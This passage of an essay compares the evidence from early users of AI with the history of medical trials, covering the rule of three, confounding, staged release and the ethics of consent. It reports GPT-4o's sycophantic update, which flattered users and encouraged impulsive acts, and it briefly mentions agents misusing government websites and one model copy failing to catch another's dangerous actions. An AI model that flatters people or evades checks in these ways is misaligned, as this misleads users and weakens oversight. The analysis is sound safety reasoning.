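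The Canadian findings are less worrying. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a generally weak market for new workers. AI could still have had a smaller additional effect in exposed jobs, and it may have affected the three countries differently.

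There is fairly good evidence that young people's prospects in the United States and France have worsened more in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, but it's much less clear how much of this is due to AI. If AI is responsible, it has mainly harmed people trying to enter those jobs.

Polls of workers are poorly suited to detecting this. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a representative poll of 1,250 employed American adults about the years 2023 to 2026. About 3% had lost a job to AI, 6% had moved into a role AI created, and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI. Reported gains outnumbered losses, but everyone polled had a job when they answered. The poll therefore missed people who had lost a job to AI and were still looking for another, as well as graduates who had yet to find a first one.

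### Where Rogers's first adopter fits

Rogers described the earliest adopters of an innovation as wealthier and better educated than later ones, partly because such people can absorb the loss if it fails. American chatbot users fit this description fairly well. A well-paid analyst who tries AI and finds it useless has lost a few hours, and has a salary and skills to cushion the loss. In this respect AI resembles the farming methods Cancian studied, which the richest farmers usually took up first.

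The description fits less well elsewhere. Ctrip's older customers adopted its assistant sooner than its younger ones, and the occupations whose work most resembled the agent skills on GitHub were not those requiring the most education. Some people use chatbots because they cannot get care. They adopt out of need and have little buffer if something goes wrong. People who write their own skills, or who installed OpenClaw to see what it could do, are closer to self-experimenters. A single figure for "AI use" combines all these people, though they adopted early for quite different reasons.

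Most non-users aren't free riding either, in the sense of letting others find the mistakes while they wait for chatbots to become more accurate. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten cited lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

Rogers's scheme fails most clearly when the adopter is an organisation. An employee whose company requires AI is at least partly a conscripted subject, since they could lose their job for refusing. A benefit claimant whose case an agency processes by computer has even less choice. A graduate who can't find work because firms have automated junior tasks is a bystander, but may well also be a first adopter who uses a chatbot at home every day.

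How often people use AI is a poor measure of the risk they bear. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant 1,000 questions a year, and one answer in twenty is bad and wastes ten minutes. The programmer loses about eight hours a year. A job applicant whom a screening system wrongly rejects may lose months of pay without ever using AI.

The limited evidence on layoffs also shows that heavy AI users are not the workers most often laid off. Gallup found that 62% of laid-off workers did not use AI (Revell 2026, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*). If about half of all workers are non-users, then non-users were roughly 1.6 times as likely as users to be laid off. But only 1% of those laid off named AI or automation as the main reason, and non-users tend to work in different industries, so the difference doesn't show that using AI protects anyone from layoffs.

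When AI threatens a job, the worker's savings and transferable skills matter as much as the chance of losing it. In an analysis reported by TechSpot, the researcher Sam Manning identified about 6.1 million American workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI and who have few savings or transferable skills. Many do clerical and administrative work, most of them women, and they often live in smaller cities such as state capitals and university towns. A programmer's job may be just as exposed, but a programmer with a year's savings can afford to spend six months looking for another one.

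## What first adopters can show about safety

Around half of American adults use chatbots, and most have come to no obvious harm. Their experience is useful to anyone deciding whether to start, but it is much better evidence about some kinds of harm than others.

### What a clean record rules out

If n people have used a technology and none has suffered a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that harm is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is r, the chance that none of the n people is harmed is (1 − r)^n. This chance is 5% when r is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one case would be more than 95%.

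If 300 users are all unharmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 unharmed users.

American regulators ran into this limit with RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus that infects infants. Before its approval in 1998, researchers had given it to about 10,000 infants. Five developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who got a placebo. The difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Doctors reported more cases once the vaccine was in general use, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. Later estimates put the extra risk at around 1 in 10,000. The main trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

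The rule also assumes that any harm is noticed and reported. If only one harmed user in ten does so, 300 users with no reported harm provide only as much evidence as 30 would with full reporting, and the bound rises to 10%.

Harms that also have other causes are even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of a group would have a heart attack this year anyway, and a drug raises that to 1.2%. A doctor with 1,000 patients on the drug would see, on average, 12 heart attacks instead of 10 and would have no reason to suspect the drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 43,000 people taking the drug and as many not taking it.

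### Slow harms and harms to society

A clean safety record is evidence only for the period in which people were observed. In the early 1990s, researchers gave fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, to 43 patients for two or four weeks and saw no liver damage. By the rule of three, the rate of such damage was probably below 7%. They then began a longer trial with 15 patients, and in the thirteenth week one suddenly developed liver failure. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes how the researchers stopped the drug at once, but seven patients still became severely ill. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. The 7% bound was reasonable, but only for treatment lasting up to four weeks.

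Rapid growth makes slow harms more dangerous. If the number of users doubles every six months, then by the time a harm with a two-year delay appears in the first users, sixteen times as many people are exposed to it. Developers also replace AI models every few months, so it may be impossible to tell which model caused a harm that took two years to develop.

Loss of skill may be one of these slow harms. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better with AI help, but when they lost it after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI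 assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it for explanations instead of handing over the work.

A ten-minute arithmetic task is weak evidence about the effects of ten years of daily AI use. But someone who has just done well on a task with AI is unlikely to report a problem, so counting complaints would miss this kind of harm.

Other harms appear only when many people use a technology. Penicillin saved many of its first patients, and resistant bacteria became common only after its use spread. Similarly, if one job applicant in a hundred uses AI to write a better cover letter, that applicant benefits and can truthfully report no problems. If nearly all of them do, employers learn little from the letters, and even the few applicants who write their own have to find another way to stand out.

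Counting users helps little here because the risk is to a job market, and a country has only one. With a sample of one, the exact upper bound on the risk is 95%.

### Hormone therapy and the women who chose it

Even a large, long study can mislead if the people who choose a technology differ from those who don't. In the 1990s many doctors prescribed hormones to women after menopause, partly because they believed the hormones prevented heart disease. Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed American nurses since 1976. In 1996 its researchers reported on 59,337 women, adjusting for other known risks of heart disease.

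The Women's Health Initiative then tested the belief by assigning women at random to hormones or a placebo. In one trial, 16,608 women took oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. In another, 10,739 women who had had hysterectomies took oestrogen alone or a placebo. The results were very different from those for the nurses:

| Treatment | Coronary disease among nurses who chose it | Coronary disease among women assigned to it |
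|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen alone | 40% lower | 9% lower |
| Oestrogen plus progestin | 61% lower | 24% higher |

The researchers stopped the combined trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Their first report estimated that 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year would have about seven more cases of coronary disease, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers, but five fewer hip fractures and six fewer bowel cancers. The increase in coronary disease might have been due to chance, since the data were consistent with anything from no increase to a 54% increase, but a 61% reduction was far outside that range.

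The usual explanation is that healthier women chose to take hormones. Users tended to be wealthier and thinner, and to exercise more. People who take their medicine reliably also tend to do well for reasons unrelated to the medicine. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs, 15% of men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28% of men who took fewer.

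The timing of the questionnaires may have mattered even more. The nurses reported their hormone use every two years, so a nurse who started treatment and had a heart attack before her next questionnaire could count as a non-user. Those recorded as current users had often already made it through the first years of treatment, which the trial later found to be the most dangerous.

Suppose 1,000 women would normally have ten heart attacks a year. Hormones raise this to 20 in the first year, but by then many of the most vulnerable women have already had theirs, so only eight occur in each later year. A study that starts counting in the second year would miss the ten extra heart attacks and find that hormones reduce heart attacks by 20%.

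In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not. Coronary disease was 42% more common among the starters in the first two years and 4% less common over the whole follow-up. Either difference could be due to chance, but both were similar to the trial's results, so the records could have given a reasonable answer all along if analysed this way.

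Age also mattered. Women in the combined trial were 63 on average, while the nurses had usually started hormones around menopause. When researchers pooled the two trials, hormones were associated with 24% less coronary disease among women less than ten years past menopause and 28% more among those at least twenty years past it. The reduction could be due to chance. Still, the nurses' results may have been a fair guide for women who started hormones around menopause, but a poor one for 65-year-olds, who were well past it.

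### Bone-marrow transplants and the missing control group

Researchers found thousands of women willing to be assigned to hormones or a placebo, but bone-marrow transplants for breast cancer became so popular that researchers struggled to recruit women for a similar trial. Doctors removed some of a woman's bone marrow, gave her chemotherapy at doses high enough to destroy the rest, and returned what they had removed. Ordinary doses shrank tumours, so it seemed plausible that much larger ones would cure more patients.

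The first transplant results looked excellent compared with those of past patients, but transplant centres chose women who were fit enough to survive the treatment and whose cancer had responded to chemotherapy. In 1997 researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas looked back at 1,581 women with advanced breast cancer who had received only standard treatment. Those who would have qualified for a transplant had lived for a median of 30 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Selecting patients this way could therefore have made a useless transplant seem to add a year of life.

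More than 30,000 women had the treatment before the main trials reported, the great majority of them outside randomised trials. A woman who joined a trial had about a 50% chance of getting standard chemotherapy instead of a transplant, which another hospital might give her straight away. Insurers at first refused to pay because the treatment was experimental. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against an insurer that had refused to cover Nelene Fox, who had died by then. Several states also required insurers to pay. These decisions may have seemed humane, but they removed much of the reason to join a trial.

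An American trial for women whose cancer had spread began in 1990, and its results appeared ten years later. It enrolled 553 women and randomly assigned 199 of those whose tumours had responded to initial chemotherapy to either a transplant or standard treatment. After three years, 32% of the transplant group were alive, compared with 38% of the standard treatment group, a difference that could be due to chance.

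Another trial took about seven years to recruit 785 women whose cancer had reached at least ten lymph nodes. Five years after treatment, 71% of women in both the high-dose and lower-dose groups were alive. The high-dose treatment had killed 33 women, about one in twelve of those assigned to it, and the lower-dose treatment had killed none. A later analysis of 15 trials with 6,210 women found that transplants delayed relapse somewhat but did not clearly help women with early-stage cancer live longer.

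If 30,000 women had the treatment over ten years and one in ten had joined a trial like this one, 300 a year would have enrolled, and the trial would have filled in under three years instead of seven. Not all of them would have been eligible, but even 150 a year would have filled it sooner. Thousands of women could then have avoided a gruelling treatment, and more might have lived.

### Programmers with and without AI

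Researchers studying AI are starting to have similar trouble keeping a control group. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

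The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the 19% figure is mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistake still matters because they were experts doing familiar work, and they got even the direction of the effect wrong. If the researchers had relied on the developers' impressions, they would have reported a large gain.

In August 2025 the trial's organiser, a research nonprofit, began a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives the estimates, where a minus sign means that AI saved time:

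| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By then, some developers were reluctant to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thinks these problems probably made AI look less useful than it was, and calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

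The follow-up does not fully support the possibility, discussed in The Next Web, that developers "refuse to work without AI". Such refusal does not seem to have affected most of the tasks or developers. The organisers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

A rough calculation suggests that the missing tasks could raise the estimated time saving a little or a lot, depending on how much AI would have helped with them. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall and 12% on tasks where they had expected it to help a lot. Suppose the missing tasks would have taken up a quarter of the developers' time without AI. If AI saved 12% on those as well, the overall saving would rise only to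 7.5%. But one developer described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours alone and two hours with AI. If all the missing tasks were like that, the overall saving would be 27%.

The follow-up is therefore decent evidence about tasks developers were still willing to do without AI, but poor evidence about the ones where they relied on it most. Asking developers directly does not solve this problem. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

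One solution is to give everyone AI and vary the version. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight. Because every participant had AI, the pilot did not measure how either model compares with no AI at all.

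Another solution is to recruit people before they adopt. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial among researchers who did not yet use coding agents, which write and run programs for the user. Four hundred of them, chosen at random, got free access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents, however, produced more research than those who had not. As with the nurses, some of that difference probably came from the kind of people who adopted. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper, so a benefit could still appear later.

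Companies often have to rely on weaker comparisons. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers and estimated that those who adopted these agents completed about 24% more code changes than they would have otherwise. This is more informative than asking the engineers how they felt, but they chose whether to adopt, so the estimate depends on correctly predicting what they would have done without the tools. Becker and colleagues also point out that AI can lead people to split the same work into more pieces, which would raise the number of changes without raising output.

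### When users like the fault

Even a good comparison group is little use if researchers measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, by giving it to a small share of users and comparing responses to the old and new versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says these users seemed to like the update and it did well on most of the company's other tests, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and finished releasing the update to everyone on 25 April.

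The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the old version that took about 24 hours.

Testing the update on ten times as many people would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked it. People tend to enjoy flattery, so their approval was a poor way to detect it. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably pushed it towards winning the same kind of approval that the company then measured. The few expert testers were more informative because they judged how the model ought to behave, although even they did not specifically identify sycophancy.

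Doctors can make a similar mistake when they rely on an early sign of success. Unwin and colleagues give the example of bardoxolone, which improved a standard measure of kidney function in people with diabetic kidney disease. Researchers then tested it in a trial of more than 2,000 people, but had to stop early because heart problems were more common among those taking it. The drug may have caused patients to retain fluid.

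OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was so obvious. A milder version might have pleased users just as much and stayed in place for months. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over testers' concerns even when users seem to like the model.

### One person first

Early use can be much more informative if someone plans it to be. In 2006, a London trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, left six men critically ill. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large. Staff infused eight healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart, giving two of them a placebo. Attarwala notes that the first man was already reacting when staff gave the drug to the sixth.

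If the staff had waited a few hours after dosing the first man, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six and learned almost as much. Later that year, an official expert group recommended that researchers give the first dose of such drugs to one person and leave enough time for any reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

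The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now treats giving the drug to one person first as the normal approach. Another person can receive a placebo at the same time. Researchers wait and review all the data before treating the rest of the group. The length of the wait depends on how the drug works and how uncertain its effects are. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing must stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in a group have severe but less serious ones.

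The guideline also recommends running all of a drug's first trials at a single site, so that one team gathers the experience. In 1968, by contrast, 64 teams of heart surgeons each learned from a few patients.

Treating one person first works well for harms that are common and fast, such as those from TGN1412, which injured every recipient within hours. When a harm is rarer, the first volunteer will probably be fine, so researchers have to rely on gradually increasing the number of people treated. Starting with one person would also have missed the danger of fialuridine, unless everyone else had waited more than three months.

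The number of users added at each step also matters. If 300 people use a technology without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, about 30 people would be harmed if the next group had 3,000 users. If the developer went straight to three million users, 30,000 would be harmed, many of them before anyone could respond.

Software companies often release updates in stages to limit the damage from a fault, but not always. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited an hour, the update would have crashed about 85,000.

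### When every user has the same model

Staged release suits AI well when a fault appears quickly in ordinary use, as CrowdStrike's did. Many copies of one model can even help, because a fault found in one copy is probably in all of them. The developer can then repair or withdraw them together, whereas doctors cannot take back a drug that 30,000 people have already swallowed. OpenAI, for example, restored the old GPT-4o in about a day.

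Shared faults are much more dangerous when an unusual event triggers them. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the company will see about one a day and soon know about the problem. But if they all have the same cause, such as a rare kind of message that reaches every agent at once, the company will see no failures until the message arrives, and then all 10,000 agents will fail on the same day.

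After its 10,000 agents run for 30 days without a failure, the company has 300,000 agent-days of experience. For faults that strike agents independently, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 per agent per day. For a fault that strikes every copy together, the company has only 30 observations, and the bound is about 10% per day. Adding another 10,000 identical agents would not improve that second bound, but testing the agents in more varied conditions would, and so would asking skilled people to attack them.

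Staged release fails against this kind of fault for the same reason. The first hundred users, or even the first million, may have no trouble because the triggering event hasn't happened yet. An attacker who discovers a message that makes the model misbehave can wait to use it until many people depend on the model. A developer can limit the damage by gradually expanding what the agents may do, as Dana Lewis did with her insulin system, along with the number of users. Keeping some work on a different system also helps, provided the two don't share the weakness.

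Using one copy of a model to check another has a similar problem. Suppose a checker misses 10% of dangerous actions in ordinary tests. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's, it should also miss about 10% of the agent's dangerous actions. But if the checker is a copy of the agent, it may miss exactly the actions that the agent misclassifies as safe, so it could miss far more than 10%.

Incident reporting transfers well to AI, and in one respect works better there than in medicine. Developers can keep logs of what their systems did and search them for earlier cases once they know what to look for. OpenAI and Anthropic both found their agents' misuse of government websites this way, though it took them weeks. Reports also need a count of how often people use the system, because 50 incidents in a thousand uses are far more worrying than 50 in a billion. People outside the company must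 also be able to report incidents, since those harmed may not be its customers.

Comparison groups work for AI too, but researchers who compare a new model with an older one may miss a fault that both share. Human drivers in the same cities are a more independent comparison for driverless taxis, and injuries are hard to overlook. When AI takes over work from people, the best comparison is usually how people did that work before, and this is easiest to arrange at the start, while some people are still doing it.

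A benefits agency that wants to use AI to help decide claims could introduce the system in half its offices, chosen at random, and wait six months before extending it to the others. It would then have to compare claimants' outcomes in the two groups, including wrongful refusals and successful appeals, as well as the staff time saved. Australia could have run a similar test of Robodebt with a few hundred claimants, checking each debt against payslips before demanding any money.

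## When consent to going first is valid

The usual argument for letting people go first with a risky technology is that competent adults are entitled to take risks they understand and freely choose. Informed consent, the rule that researchers must explain a study to people and get their agreement before including them, rests on the same reasoning. The argument also assumes that the choice endangers nobody else. With a new technology, any of these four conditions can fail.

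Competence to consent depends on the decision. Someone with early dementia may be able to choose where to live but not whether to join a complicated drug trial. Young children can't consent at all, so a parent has to decide for them, as in the case of a one-year-old who used a home-made insulin system. Teenagers fall in between, and many try chatbots without asking anyone.

### Agreeing to an unknown risk

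People may be able to consent to a risk that they can't fully understand because nobody knows how large it is. When Barry Marshall drank his culture of bacteria, he didn't know how ill he would become, but he knew roughly what kind of illness to expect and knew that he was guessing about the rest. People can reasonably accept unknown odds if they know that the odds are unknown and have thought about the worst result.

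It is much harder to consent to a risk nobody has thought of. Van de Poel (2015) points out in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that medical researchers usually know what a treatment might do, even if they can't say how often. With other new technologies, the information a rational person would want sometimes doesn't exist.

Limiting exposure makes up for some of this ignorance. A volunteer can agree to one small dose, see what happens and then decide about the next. The researchers also have to tell the volunteer about any new danger they discover, because the volunteer agreed based on what was known at the start. The terms people accept when they open an account with an AI company rarely work this way. Someone who clicked "agree" in January may by June be using a model that did not exist when they agreed.

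### Mistaking research for treatment

People can also misunderstand a risk that researchers have explained to them. In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues described the therapeutic misconception, in which patients assume that a study will be run in their interests, as ordinary treatment is. A doctor normally picks a treatment to suit the patient, but researchers running a trial may assign one by chance, fix the dose and rule out other drugs. The confusion is understandable because treatment and research often take place in the same building with the same staff. *Hans Jonas and the Ethics of Human Subjects Research* (2020) describes how the rise of the teaching hospital blurred the distinction between care and experiment in the 1960s.

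*False Hopes and Best Data* (1987), by Appelbaum and colleagues, reported interviews with patients who had agreed to join psychiatric studies. Of 80 patients, 55 did not understand that chance would decide their treatment, and 32 said the researchers would choose it based on each patient's needs. In 2004 Appelbaum, Charles Lidz and Thomas Grisso reported interviews with 225 people in 44 trials of many kinds. About 31% wrongly believed the trial would tailor treatment to them, and 51% had unrealistic ideas about their chance of benefiting.

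The 51% figure may overstate the problem, because it may count hope as misunderstanding. A cancer patient who knows that a drug shrinks 18% of tumours may still say "I think it will work for me". Her optimism matters for consent only if she would decide differently with the true odds in mind. Suppose a patient with two years left wants to maximise their expected survival, and is offered an operation that will either give them five years or kill them. They should accept only if the chance of success is at least 40%. If they sincerely believe it is 50% when it is 18%, they will agree to an operation that they should refuse by their own standards.

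Longer consent forms don't seem to improve understanding much. In a 2004 review of ways to improve it, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel found that the most promising was having someone spend more time talking to the participant.

AI companies can create a similar misconception. A person who confides in a chatbot may assume the company has adjusted its replies to help them, when the company is comparing two versions to see which one users prefer. Users who received OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o during its test were in roughly this position.

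### Choosing freely when the alternatives are bad

A dying patient may feel they have no choice but to accept an experimental treatment. Most philosophers distinguish this from coercion, which normally involves a threat to make someone worse off. Christiaan Barnard did not cause Louis Washkansky's heart disease, and his offer of a transplant gave Washkansky another option. The Newgate prisoners are a more doubtful case because the Crown controlled both their punishment and the pardon that would spare them. An employer who tells staff to use an AI agent or leave is more like the Crown than Barnard, because the employer controls what happens to those who refuse.

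An offer can be unfair even if it involves no threats. The exploitation objection is that a researcher or company takes advantage of someone's desperation to get terms that a better-off person would refuse. Consent doesn't answer this objection, because desperate people can still consent. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that exploitation can even benefit both sides, and van de Poel cites him in saying that informed consent is usually not enough to prevent exploitation.

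The usual reply is that refusing the offer leaves the desperate person worse off. If a company may lawfully ignore someone, it seems odd to say that it wrongs them by making an offer they prefer to being ignored.

Suppose a volunteer would join a drug trial for any fee above $1,000, and the company would pay up to $10,000. If the company offers $1,200, the volunteer gains $200 and the company gains $8,800, which looks like exploitation. Banning the trial would cost the volunteer $200. But if the law instead required a fee of $4,000, the company would still run the trial and the volunteer would gain $3,000. The fact that the volunteer gains from the original offer is therefore an argument against a ban, but not against requiring better terms. The required fee can also be set too high. If the company had been willing to pay only $2,000, the $4,000 rule would have ended the trial.

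This happened on a larger scale in 2001, when an American company, Discovery Laboratories, planned a trial in Latin America of Surfaxin, a drug for premature babies whose lungs had trouble staying open. Half of the 650 babies would receive a placebo, even though similar drugs already saved lives. The company argued that the hospitals couldn't provide those drugs anyway and that it would improve their intensive care, so even the placebo group would benefit. Critics answered that it would never have proposed such a trial in the United States. The company gave up the placebo group and tested Surfaxin against existing drugs, in a trial that still included Latin American hospitals.

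In that case the objection led to fairer terms. But any hospital in the first plan but not the second lost the promised equipment, so the reply also had some merit. Anyone rejecting an unfair offer on someone else's behalf should first find out whether the other side would improve it or withdraw it. The same applies when a company offers people without a therapist a free counselling chatbot on condition that it can keep their conversations. If the company would offer the chatbot without that condition, there is little reason to allow the condition.

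Even completely free consent covers only the person who gives it. Beata Halassy could accept the risk of injecting herself with live viruses, but not on behalf of people who might catch them from her. Similarly, the users who connected OpenClaw to their inboxes could not consent for everyone who had written to them.

### Hans Jonas and the order of asking

Requiring consent also doesn't settle whom researchers should ask. They can usually get consent most easily from people who are poor, dependent or ill. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 studies that he considered unethical, including one in which doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients. Two years later the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a conference on human experimentation and invited Hans Jonas to speak. Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing* notes that the subject was fairly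 new to Jonas, who had been working on the philosophy of the organism.

Jonas thought that an experiment wrongs people by turning them into samples, and that permission alone doesn't put this right. The person has to adopt the aim of the research as their own. He concluded that researchers should recruit themselves first, then other people who understand the work, care about it and are free to refuse. They should turn to poorly informed and dependent people last, and only for stronger reasons. Sick people should take part only in research on their own disease. Jonas recognised that this order was the reverse of the convenient one, and that society might lose some of its most useful members. He accepted slower medical progress because he thought progress was usually optional.

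For the same reason, Jonas thought that people have no duty to volunteer except in widespread medical emergencies. Fethe (1993), in *Beyond voluntary consent*, defends this part of the argument but rejects his ranking of volunteers, which Fethe thinks weakens Jonas's position. If taking part is a gift that nobody owes, it is hard to see why researchers should rank volunteers by motive. A student who understands a study and joins for the money has given valid consent on the usual view, yet Jonas would put her behind a professor who believes in the project. Devotion to a cause can also cloud a person's judgement of risk, as it may have for Jesse Lazear, who was deeply committed to yellow fever research.

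Jonas's ordering is easier to defend as a rule for researchers to follow than as a way to judge volunteers. A professor can misjudge a risk, but he doesn't volunteer because he needs the researcher's approval or has nowhere else to go.

The Belmont Report of 1979, by contrast, includes a principle of justice alongside respect for persons and beneficence, and applies it to the choice of research subjects. Congress had set up the commission that wrote the report after newspapers revealed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report says researchers should not reserve promising studies for patients they like and put other patients in risky ones. They should recruit some groups before others, such as adults before children, and avoid relying on groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results.

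Jonas would choose participants by whether they understand and share the aim. Belmont's criteria also include whether they will benefit, so the two can favor different people. In a late-stage malaria vaccine trial, farmers in a malarial region would be natural participants under Belmont because they need the vaccine. Jonas would start with the scientists who designed it, who may live where there is no malaria.

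In practice, the order has often been the opposite of the one Jonas proposed. Inoculation was tried on prisoners, then orphans, then princesses, and drug companies tested on prisoners and later on paid volunteers who needed the money. One exception came during the Covid pandemic, when tens of thousands of people registered with the campaign group 1Day Sooner as willing to be infected for research. In 2021 British researchers exposed 36 healthy volunteers under 30 to the virus. Eighteen became infected, and none became seriously ill.

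Choosing such volunteers also limited what that trial could show. The researchers knew exactly when each infection had started, so they could track its development with unusual precision, but they learned almost nothing about the danger to an 80-year-old. Even for young adults, 18 infections without serious illness are consistent with a risk of up to about 15%.

Excluding people from trials to protect them can leave little evidence about how treatments affect them. In 1977 American drug regulators advised companies to exclude most women who could become pregnant from early trials, and they dropped the policy only in 1993. Jonas's ordering therefore works best at the start, when a study needs few people and tests something basic, such as whether a drug causes immediate harm. Later trials need people who resemble the eventual patients, with extra protection for those least able to refuse.

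AI companies already follow something like this ordering when they let their own staff try a model before the public. Engineers are well placed to notice that an agent deletes files it should have kept, but they are much less likely to discover that a chatbot makes a lonely fifteen-year-old feel worse. If the company tests a model only on its own staff, teenagers still become test subjects once it is released, without the monitoring a trial would provide.

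### New technologies as social experiments

A company must test a cancer drug for years before selling it, but Apple could launch the iPhone without any trials of its effects on society. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) uses this contrast to introduce the work of Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology. He regards a technology as experimental when people have so little experience of using it that nobody can easily assess its risks and benefits. In his view, introducing such a technology is an experiment on society.

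The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had earlier proposed informed consent for such experiments. Van de Poel rejects this as the main test because it may be impossible to identify everyone affected, and because asking them all would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to others. Even if each person independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone agrees is 37% for 1,000 people and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 people.

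He goes back to the principles behind medical ethics and derives sixteen conditions from them:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in (early choices that are costly to change later); avoid undermining resilience |
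| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

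The conditions on autonomy replace individual consent with collective approval. A majority could then sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, so people also need a say, the ability to withdraw and a fair share of the benefits. Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, and he expects to revise the list as people use it.

This flexibility makes the framework hard to apply against a determined developer, who can always argue that a risk was contained "as far as reasonably possible". But the framework does identify what went wrong in some earlier cases. Robodebt shows that approval by a legitimate body is weak protection on its own. It came from an elected government, so it arguably had democratic approval, but it failed on monitoring, gradual expansion and the right to withdraw, and compensation came years late.

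The right to withdraw is also hard to provide for some technologies. Someone can stop using a chatbot, but a pedestrian can't withdraw from an experiment with driverless cars except by staying off the streets. Pedestrians therefore have to rely more on the other conditions.

### The European rules on testing AI

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives benefits. The version in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. *Article 60* sets out what a developer must do to run such a test outside a regulatory sandbox, a test programme supervised by the authorities.

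The developer must submit a plan to the national regulator. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last six months, and the developer can extend it for another six by notifying the regulator and explaining why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their personal data deleted. The developer is liable for damage under existing law.

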